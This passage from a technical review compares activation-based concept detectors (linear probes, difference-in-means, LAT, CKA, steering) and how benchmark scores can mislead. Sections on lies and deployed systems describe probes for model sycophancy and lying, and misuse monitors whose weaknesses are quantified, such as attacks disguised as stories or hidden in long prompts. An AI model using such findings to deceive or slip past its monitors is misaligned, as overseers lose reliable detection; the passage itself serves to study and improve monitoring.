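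An AUROC of 0.94 on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that reading activations has much advantage over reading the text. The advantage could be larger for concepts that have no characteristic words.

### When positives are rare

Half of the passages in the main test are positive, but most concepts are rare in ordinary text. *AxBench* therefore repeated the test with 3,600 more negative passages, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The methods ranked in roughly the same order, but the F1 scores of LAT and PCA fell substantially.

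As in the earlier F1 example, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections when positives are this rare. The benchmark also used the threshold that gave each method its highest F1. A deployed detector would probably do worse, because someone has to set its threshold in advance.

### Images

*SwordBench* made a similar comparison on images, using the final-layer representations of three vision models. It trained each detector on up to 500 positive and 500 negative images. The table shows AUROCs for the model DINOv2, averaged over 39 of the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a set of face photographs, and over four of the eight concepts in ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs:

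| Method | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Linear support vector machine (SVM) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| SVM with an RBF kernel (non-linear) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained transformer (non-linear) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The non-linear classifiers did no better than the linear ones, which supports using linear probes for these concepts. The probe beat difference-in-means, unlike on *AxBench*. That gap is uncertain on ISIC, with only four concepts, but the CelebA result is based on many more.

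Correlated attributes are a likely cause. Most bald people in photographs are men, so the difference between the average bald face and the average non-bald face also includes much of the difference between men and women. A trained classifier can put less weight on features that baldness shares with other attributes. On CelebA, the cosine similarity between an attribute's direction and the most similar direction for another attribute averaged 0.82 for difference-in-means, 0.30 for the logistic probe and 0.17 for the linear SVM.

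The number of training examples may matter too. With the vision model SigLIP, difference-in-means stopped improving at around 300, while the trained classifiers were still improving at 500. *AxBench* used only 72 positive passages per concept.

LAT's low scores in *SwordBench* may have a different cause. *SwordBench* always subtracts a negative example from a positive one before running PCA, so the centring problem described earlier may have removed the concept. LAT also did poorly when each pair consisted of the same picture with and without a watermark, which should have been ideal for it. Its F1 scores on two such tests were 0.51 and 0.54, compared with 0.88 and 0.77 for difference-in-means. However, projecting out LAT's direction removed most of the watermark's effect on the image classifier, so the direction was related to the watermark.

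### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

A more flexible method might still be worthwhile when training data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this for probes trained on SAE features in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players, and worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

The researchers first trained five kinds of classifier on ordinary activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they chose the classifier with the highest AUROC on validation examples and recorded its AUROC on test examples. They then added logistic probes trained on 16 or 128 SAE features and repeated the selection. An SAE probe had the highest validation AUROC in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUROC fell slightly.

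The SAE probes also failed to help on average with as few as two training examples, with 5% to 95% of the data positive, or with up to half of the labels wrong. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, they often did worse than logistic regression. In a task of detecting whether a sentence mentions a living room, one of the probe's eight features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024.

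Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that a logistic probe on ordinary activations is a reasonable default even when data are scarce or noisy, but the researchers did not test difference-in-means or LAT.

### Turning CKA and cosine distance into detectors

CKA compares sets of inputs, so it cannot score one input by itself. Centring a single activation subtracts it from itself and leaves nothing to compare. Using CKA as a detector therefore requires labelled reference examples and a rule for comparing the new input with them.

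The simplest rule is to assign a new activation h to the class with the nearer mean. If m is the midpoint between the class means, expanding the squared distances gives

‖h − μ₋‖² − ‖h − μ₊‖² = 2Δμ·(h − m)

The right-hand side is the difference-in-means score with its threshold halfway between the classes.

Cosine scoring leads to almost the same detector. After subtracting m, the two class means lie at Δμ/2 and −Δμ/2. The cosine with the positive mean minus the cosine with the negative mean is

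2Δμ·(h − m) / (‖Δμ‖ · ‖h − m‖)

This score has the same sign as the previous one, so with a threshold of zero both detectors make the same decisions. Their AUROCs can differ because cosine scoring divides by the activation's distance from the midpoint. If the concept lies along the first coordinate, the centred activations (1, 0) and (1, 20) have the same projection onto the concept direction, but their cosines with it are 1 and 0.05. Large variation unrelated to the concept can therefore bring the cosine score of a clear positive close to the threshold.

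Kernel-target alignment can also supply a rule: add the new input to a balanced reference set, first labelled as positive and then as negative, and keep the label that gives the higher alignment. With n reference examples and h measured from their mean, the numerator of the alignment becomes

‖(n/2)Δμ ± (n/(n + 1))h‖²

with a plus sign for the positive label. The denominator is the same for both labels, so the positive label wins exactly when Δμ·h is above zero. This is the difference-in-means decision again.

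The accuracy of difference-in-means is thus a good guide to what these detectors can achieve with a linear kernel. One method in *SwordBench*, FastCAV, uses the direction from the overall mean to the positive mean. With balanced classes, this is the direction of Δμ. FastCAV had the same AUROCs as difference-in-means, 0.83 and 0.86.

An RBF kernel would make the alignment rule depend on nearby examples instead of class means, so it could detect a concept that forms several clusters. But the non-linear classifiers in *SwordBench* did no better than linear ones, so the kernel may not improve accuracy much.

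### Truth on other datasets

These comparisons mostly use test data similar to the training data. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a study posted on an online forum, measured how well probes transfer between 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. It trained about 1,500 probes at ten layers, using eight methods, including LAT, difference-in-means, LDA and logistic regression. Recovered accuracy, its measure of transfer, is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on that dataset.

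From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% on average. The best recovered 92.8%. It was a difference-in-means probe at layer 21, trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries. Most methods differed little on average, though supervised methods appeared to do better than unsupervised ones.

These percentages make transfer look better than it is. If the best probe on a dataset with two possible answers is 90% accurate, random guessing is 50% accurate and so recovers 56% of the best probe's accuracy. A probe that recovers 80% is only 72% accurate.

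LDA was the exception. It did better than difference-in-means on the dataset it was trained on and much worse on others, and Marks and Tegmark found the same pattern. The earlier two-coordinate example suggests why. LDA used the second coordinate to cancel a fluctuation that both coordinates shared. If the coordinates vary just as much in a new dataset but independently, subtracting the second adds noise instead of removing it. LDA's AUROC then falls from 0.98 to 0.75, while difference-in-means stays at 0.81.

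A logistic probe can fail in the same way because it also learns to cancel unrelated variation. This is a reason to prefer difference-in-means when the inputs are likely to change, even if the probe has a higher validation score.

### Lies and deception

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and found that transfer depends heavily on the kind of truth or dishonesty. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another, but they failed to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They also failed on "expectation-inverted lying", a dataset that, as its name suggests, reverses the usual expectation of honesty.

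A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the scores were related to truth but had the wrong sign. Discovering this would require labels for the new data. Training on all the types together gave high scores on every dataset, which shows that a shared direction exists even though training on one type does not reliably find it.

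*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a similar result on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. One probe was trained on the honest and dishonest instruction pairs used in representation engineering, and another was applied to the model's reply to a follow-up question. Neither detected lies about hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on the benchmark itself did, so the information was present in the activations.

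It would be useful to predict transfer before collecting labels. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights, w₁ and w₂, is a poor guide because it ignores how much the activations vary in each direction. *The Geometry of Lies* recounts that a covariance-weighted cosine predicted transfer better. A natural way to define it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

where Σ is the covariance of the activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the earlier layer where the concept's coordinate had a variance of about 1 and an irrelevant one had a variance of 100, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) have an ordinary cosine of 0.89, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.20.

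Perfect transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a logistic probe for lies in a small Qwen model transferred between geography, science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie came from a prompt that began a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short direct question, so the probe may have detected the game rather than the lie. When trained on geography and tested on science, it had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. Such high scores in early layers would be surprising if the probe were detecting lies.

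The prompt also matters when researchers build deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 of them and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, more than the training data, the layer or the rule for combining tokens. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, and choosing a separate probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. Part of the larger gain is luck, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing their results.

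### Risky requests in deployed systems

AI companies use probes mainly to save computation, since a probe reuses activations that the model has already produced. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the work behind the probes that Google deployed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. These are some of their results:

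| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Selected attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

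The weighted error covers all nine test sets and gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that a language model rewrote as part of a story.

The first two rows show how much the rule for combining tokens matters. If 500 tokens of an attack score +5 each and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score −1 each, the mean is almost exactly −1, so the attack barely affects it. Taking the maximum finds the attack but gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of that length would set off the detector 59% of the time.

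The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so it is no longer linear. Training a related probe directly on long prompts gave a similar weighted error (2.38%) but took 22 times the resources.

Google's selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

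Other companies combine probes with language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system with a linear probe as its first stage and a group of classifiers as its second. Of the four systems compared, it resisted attacks best and used the least computation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer.

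A probe with enough training data can also detect concepts more accurately than a language model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Reflection AI's model Beam. They labelled more than a million pieces of conversation, each a separate request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces and the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

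This comparison favours the probe because the same automated procedure labelled the training and test data. The probe could learn that procedure's policy from a million examples, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt. The result was closer on a separate set of single requests, where the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe raised an alarm in 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, though Kimi K3 scored each session as a whole.

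Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked against Beam. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test attacks against it might do better.

Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the model's existing processors reduced output speed by 4.8% and increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

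LAT in its original form is harder to use for continuous monitoring because, as Abdelwahab and colleagues point out, its template requires a separate run of the model for each check. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) uses the name "prompted probing" for methods that also require extra computation when a check is run.

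That extra run now takes less computation because a model can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each response from Anthropic's Claude and have the model assess the conversation in a few tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they cannot be compared directly with the probes' detection rates.

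## Does a high score mean the method has found the concept?

A high detection score shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the label. It doesn't show that the detector has found the intended concept rather than something that accompanies it, or that the model uses what the detector reads. People who say they have found a concept may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

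| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The label is decodable | High accuracy or AUROC on new inputs | The detector may respond to topic, wording or background |
| The direction matches the concept | The detector still works when the usual accompaniments are missing or reversed | The model may ignore the direction |
| The model uses the direction | Removing it during ordinary runs impairs behaviour that depends on the concept | The removal may have done general damage |
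| Changing the direction changes behaviour | Steering has a specific effect that random directions lack | The model may not normally use that direction |

High scores on new inputs from probes, difference-in-means and LAT support the claim that the label is decodable. Kernel-target alignment and the cosine distance between classes can support it too, but only if they are well above a suitable baseline. CKA between two layers uses no labels, so it supports none of the four claims.

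Evidence that a method detects a concept, that the model uses it, or that it can be steered doesn't establish the other two. Removing the features that Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe relied on never changed the next word. In one *MAXBENCH* model, random directions around the concept's mean steered nearly as well as the recovered directions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders and sparse probes separated concepts well on correlational measures, but this didn't predict whether steering one concept would leave the others unchanged.

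### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because the representation makes the label easy to read or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their probes read the activation for a word and chose its part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

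selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags have to stay fixed for each word. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing learned in training would apply to the test set, and every probe would score at chance.

Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, that a share s of the test words also appeared in training, and that the probe has memorised the random labels of a share m of those. If it guesses the rest, its control accuracy is ½ + ½sm. With s = 0.9, two probes might compare like this:

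| Probe | Share memorised (m) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 100% | 96% | 95% | 1 |
| Linear probe | 20% | 94% | 59% | 35 |

The network is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached almost the same score by memorising words. The linear probe could not.

The real results had the same pattern. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6, while its accuracy on real tags barely changed, at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

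Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the word embeddings, so its higher accuracy may come partly from individual words being easier to recognise there.

Control tasks need adjustment for concepts that belong to whole sentences. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one with random labels for the inputs. If the task has two balanced labels and no sentence appears twice, every probe scores about 50% on the test set, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus about 50 points. A useful control bases its random labels on a feature that recurs across the training and test sets.

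*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state comes from. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. Selectivity, measured as the difference in AUROC from this second control, was positive for all 50 probes at the layers in the main text, averaging 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

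### Is a weak probe safer?

Many researchers prefer linear probes because a simple probe can't do much of the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information R contains about T. The probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no distinction between the probe learning the task and the representation containing the answer.

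Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by this argument, a powerful enough probe could find the same concept in the raw text. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. A layer can still change how easy the concept is to extract, but Pimentel and colleagues say that ease of extraction needs a more formal definition.

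A linear probe's weakness can be a safeguard. If a linear probe succeeds on a network's activations but would fail on simpler features of the text, the network must have done some of the computation that makes the concept readable. This safeguard is only partial, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right. A linear probe can also use a simple confound, such as text length, if the positive texts are longer and length is linearly readable.

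*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a way to judge probes. In its experiments, a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes tested, although another of the paper's experiments suggested that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that the representation must contain no information about a random task. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations often identify the word, so the representation does supply part of the information the probe needs to predict the tag.

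### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. Send the first block without compression, which takes one bit per label if there are two possible labels.
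2. Have both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
4. Repeat until the receiver has every label.

The description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels. Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels, and the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 once it has learned the task. Each label then takes about 0.152 bits, compared with 1 bit while the probe is predicting at chance. If the probe learns the task from the first 100 labels, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. If it predicts at chance until it has seen 500, the total is 576 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

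Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, but their description length was longer for all ten.

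Description length is therefore better than accuracy at exposing memorisation, but a good score doesn't show that the probe has found the concept. If every positive text contains the same giveaway word, the labels compress very well even if the probe detects only that word.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can detect a concept without being trained on any examples of it. They first trained an ordinary probe for an object, such as a car. They then collected 50 images without a car that the probe had classified as positive, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second probe was 74% accurate at detecting the real object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the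 directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same scenes.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations, such as roads around cars. The experiment alone doesn't prove this. Suppose that a probe had found a perfect concept direction and made mistakes only because of random noise. Its false positives would be the negatives that noise had pushed along that direction, so a second probe trained on them would recover much of it and would also detect the concept. Their other tests are stronger evidence. They call the degree to which a direction captures its intended concept "concept alignment" and measure it in three ways:

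- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced by random ones that don't contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence in a probe's score that comes from inside the object's outline.
- Augmentation robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δz|/‖Δz‖, where v is the unit-length concept direction and Δz is the change in activation when the image is flipped, turned grey or otherwise altered without removing the concept.

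These are some of the results for probes trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images:

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained to match object outlines | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| The same, with one weight per channel at every position | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

On images with new backgrounds, the logistic probe was barely better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the images looking unnatural, but the probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same images. The robustness scores are harder to interpret because even a random direction would score about 0.99, since in 4,096 dimensions it would be nearly perpendicular to most changes.

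More training data made the logistic probe more accurate, but not difference-in-means. If a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one image without it hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone. For the concept "dog", they used Kim and colleagues' TCAV score to test how the direction affected the network's predictions. The scores for dog breeds stood out at most layers but not at several late ones. They attribute the late-layer results to poor alignment, since labels usually become easier to separate with depth. The advice fits Billa's finding that a probe can be over 93% accurate at every layer, including those where steering fails. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' evidence for it comes from one concept in one image network, and they say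 the relationship between layer and alignment needs further analysis.

### Correct answers and probable answers

In language models, a similar confound arises when a concept correlates with the probability the model assigns to its outputs. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that probes for correctness, safety and social bias mostly track the model's answer probabilities. An answer's probability here is the total over all the ways the model could express it.

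Researchers trained two sets of correctness probes, always with the correct answer as the positive example. The model preferred the correct answer in the first set's training data and the wrong answer in the second's. The researchers tested both sets on the same new questions and compared them with a simple baseline, the average log-probability of each answer's text. The first set did better than the baseline in all twelve comparisons, and the second did worse in all twelve.

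Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the positive example. The training pairs contained no correct answers, but the probes still identified correct answers better than the baseline on two of three datasets. The effect of steering also depended on probability. In Gemma-3-4B, a fixed vector built to favour correct answers favoured the wrong answer on questions where the model had initially given it a higher probability.

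The experiments show that labeling answers as correct or incorrect is often not enough to isolate correctness. The model may still have a separate direction for correctness, since probability may be easier to learn from these examples. A fairer test would include many correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth by using negated statements.

### How measurement choices affect steering

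Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour, but the result depends on how strongly researchers steer, at which layer, and how they measure the effect. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined these choices in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means direction for each concept, such as Paris, from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences.

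With a common set-up, steering seemed to become more effective as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same coefficient meant a different push in each model. The length of the concept direction ranged from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation, with no clear relation to model size. Wu and colleagues instead set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

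h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

where d is the concept direction. They added three further controls:

- They chose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and tested them on another.
- They required the Paris direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the reverse, and random directions to do neither.
- They compared the results with a null distribution and calculated confidence intervals.

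At a fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed varied erratically across the five Qwen3 models: 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. When the layer and strength were chosen using other concepts, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. Steering had a significant effect in every model, but the trend with model size was no longer significant.

That doesn't show model size is irrelevant. The estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw units and the fixed layer but used the Paris–Tokyo comparison, the estimate was 0.22, also not significant. The corrections therefore removed the evidence for a trend but didn't reduce the estimate.

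The audit also supports the distinction between decoding information from a model and showing that the model uses it. Linear probes recovered the latitude and longitude of cities in all 17 models, explaining roughly 43% to 68% of the variance, compared with almost none after the labels were shuffled. This supports only the claim that location can be decoded. In another experiment, the researchers looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English and removed them. A neuron can respond strongly to a language without mattering much for processing it, and the results differed with the method used to rank neurons. When the researchers ranked them by estimated effect on the loss, Chinese-specific damage was significant in all 17 models and English-specific damage in only five. When they ranked them by how strongly they responded to each language, each kind of damage was significant in seven of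 the nine models tested.

A change in the output can also be less specific than it seems. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a certain kind of invalid argument. A vector that makes the answer "invalid" more likely for every argument would correct those mistakes and seem to repair the model's reasoning, but it would also make the model reject valid arguments. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested for this by steering on rules that the model already handled well. It found that localised steering often imposed a general bias toward one label instead of repairing the reasoning.

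### Do steering vectors contain the right features?

In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla tested whether steering vectors match the concepts they are named after. The test decomposes steering vectors into SAE features, which often have labels such as "baseball". If a steering vector encodes baseball, the baseball feature should appear in its decomposition.

Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The SAE feature for the concept was among the 20 most similar to the steering vector in at most 0.4% of cases, or about four concepts in 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than picking 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,000, which would include the right one 0.125% of the time. Some vectors did align with SAE features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors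 trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most, although they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

One objection is that the feature labels may be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them with the tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. With these labels, the features steered much better than *AxBench* had reported. Their performance was close to that of a light form of fine-tuning, but still below that of prompting. The comparison favours the relabelled features, because the procedure kept the 50 best matches whereas *AxBench* fixed its concepts in advance. Label errors are also unlikely to explain all of Shukla's result, because even if half the labels were wrong, an otherwise perfect test would still recover about half the features.

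The decomposition itself is a more serious problem. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, separately passed a steering vector for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) and a vector of zeros through an SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The two strongest features were the same for both, with activations of 95.04 and 36.34 for the steering vector and 89.06 and 35.94 for the zeros. These values came mainly from constants inside the SAE, which offset components found in every ordinary activation. A steering vector is made by subtracting one set of activations from another, which removes those components and leaves the constants with nothing to offset. Making the steering vector longer doesn't bring the components back.

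SAEs also can't represent negative amounts of a feature. If a feature has an activation of 5 on the negative examples and 0 on the positive ones, its true contribution to the steering vector is −5, but its activation in the SAE's output is 0. Of the features active on Mayne and colleagues' prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones.

Shukla's result is good evidence that a steering vector can work without resembling the SAE feature with the same name. It is weaker evidence that the vector lacks the concept, because the concept may be spread over many features or the decomposition may fail to show it. It would be useful to build vectors from known SAE features, scale them to the length of real steering vectors, and see whether the test recovers those features.

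Even a clearly labelled feature may work poorly for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a Kendall correlation of about 0.298 between SAEs' rankings on interpretability and on steering. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

### Baselines for similarity scores

A similarity score, like a probe's accuracy, can be high just because the positive and negative examples differ in topic, length or format. Suppose that 80 of 100 political texts are positive, but only 20 of 100 sports texts are. If the average activations for politics and sport are 10 units apart, the positive and negative means will be 6 units apart (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10), even if the concept has no effect at all. This difference will affect both kernel-target alignment and the cosine distance between class means.

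The usual check is to shuffle the labels many times and recalculate the score each time. If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. But this tests only whether the labels are related to the activations in any way. In the example, an ordinary shuffle breaks the link between topic and label, so the real labels would score much higher than the shuffled ones.

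Shuffling labels separately within each topic preserves the link between topic and label. The class means then stay about 6 units apart, which is the right baseline for the concept. If the real labels put them 6.1 units apart, and the concept's effect is perpendicular to the topic's, the concept accounts for only √(6.1² − 6²), or 1.1 units. Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups of similar length or format, as the chain-of-thought study did within positions.

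CKA between two layers needs a different check because there are no labels to shuffle. If half the inputs are questions and half are statements, both layers may separate them by format, which can produce a high CKA regardless of how either layer represents the concept. Calculating CKA within each format, or subtracting each format's mean activation first, reduces this effect. The shuffled control that Murphy and colleagues recommend shows how much of the score is bias.

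Testing a method on an untrained network shows how much of its score comes from the inputs and the architecture. Hewitt and Liang ran a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings but random weights above them, and a linear probe on it identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. In a similar test, Voita and Titov got accuracies of 95.7% with random weights and 97.8% with trained ones, but sending the labels took 294 kilobits with the random weights and only 192 with the trained ones. So even when an untrained network scores high, training may have added something that the measure is too coarse to show. The same check exposed a problem with CKA in Usama and Chang's experiments, where it gave models with random weights higher similarity scores than trained ones.

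Researchers can control for confounds by matching their texts before calculating a score. To study truth, they could write true and false versions of the same sentences, each as a statement and as a question with an answer, and keep the lengths equal. They can then measure the difference between true and false separately in each format. If the difference nearly disappears in one format, or its directions in the two formats are unrelated, the pooled score probably reflects something other than truth alone. Matching rarely removes every clue from the wording, so a classifier that uses only the text is a useful final check, especially since word counts did almost as well as the best detector on *AxBench*.

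## What can a benchmark comparison of these methods show?

A benchmark can show which method does a particular job best on particular data with the chosen settings. It can't produce one fair ranking of CKA, cosine distance, linear probes and representation engineering, because they need different information and return different kinds of result. No published study appears to have scored all four on localisation, layer selection and detection.

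Some studies compare some of these methods. AxBench tests probes, difference-in-means and a version of LAT but leaves out CKA and cosine distance. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) also leaves out both. Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 similarity measures but no concept detectors. Usama and Chang applied CKA, Procrustes analysis, cosine similarity and activation patching to language models to study what system prompts change, but did not score the methods against one another.

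### Converting one kind of output into another

To enter every method in the same contest, someone has to convert their outputs:

| Method | What it returns | Conversion needed | Advantage conferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between layers | One score per pair of layers | To choose a layer, pick a reference layer | Favours layers that resemble the reference |
| Kernel-target alignment | One score per layer | To score an input, try it with each label | Turns it into difference-in-means |
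| Cosine distance | One number per pair of vectors | Choose an origin and reference vectors | Labelled class means bring in the concept |
| Linear probe | One score per input | To rank layers, use held-out AUROC | Training and test reward the same thing |
| Difference-in-means | A direction | For yes-or-no answers, choose a threshold | A threshold fitted to the test data raises F1 |
| LAT | A direction without a sign | Use labels to choose the sign | Matched pairs cancel unrelated variation |

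These conversions can determine which method scores highest. Choosing LAT's sign on the test data lets even a useless direction score above chance. With 36 positive and 36 negative test passages, about the size of an AxBench test, a random direction's AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05, so taking the better sign gives about 0.55 on average.

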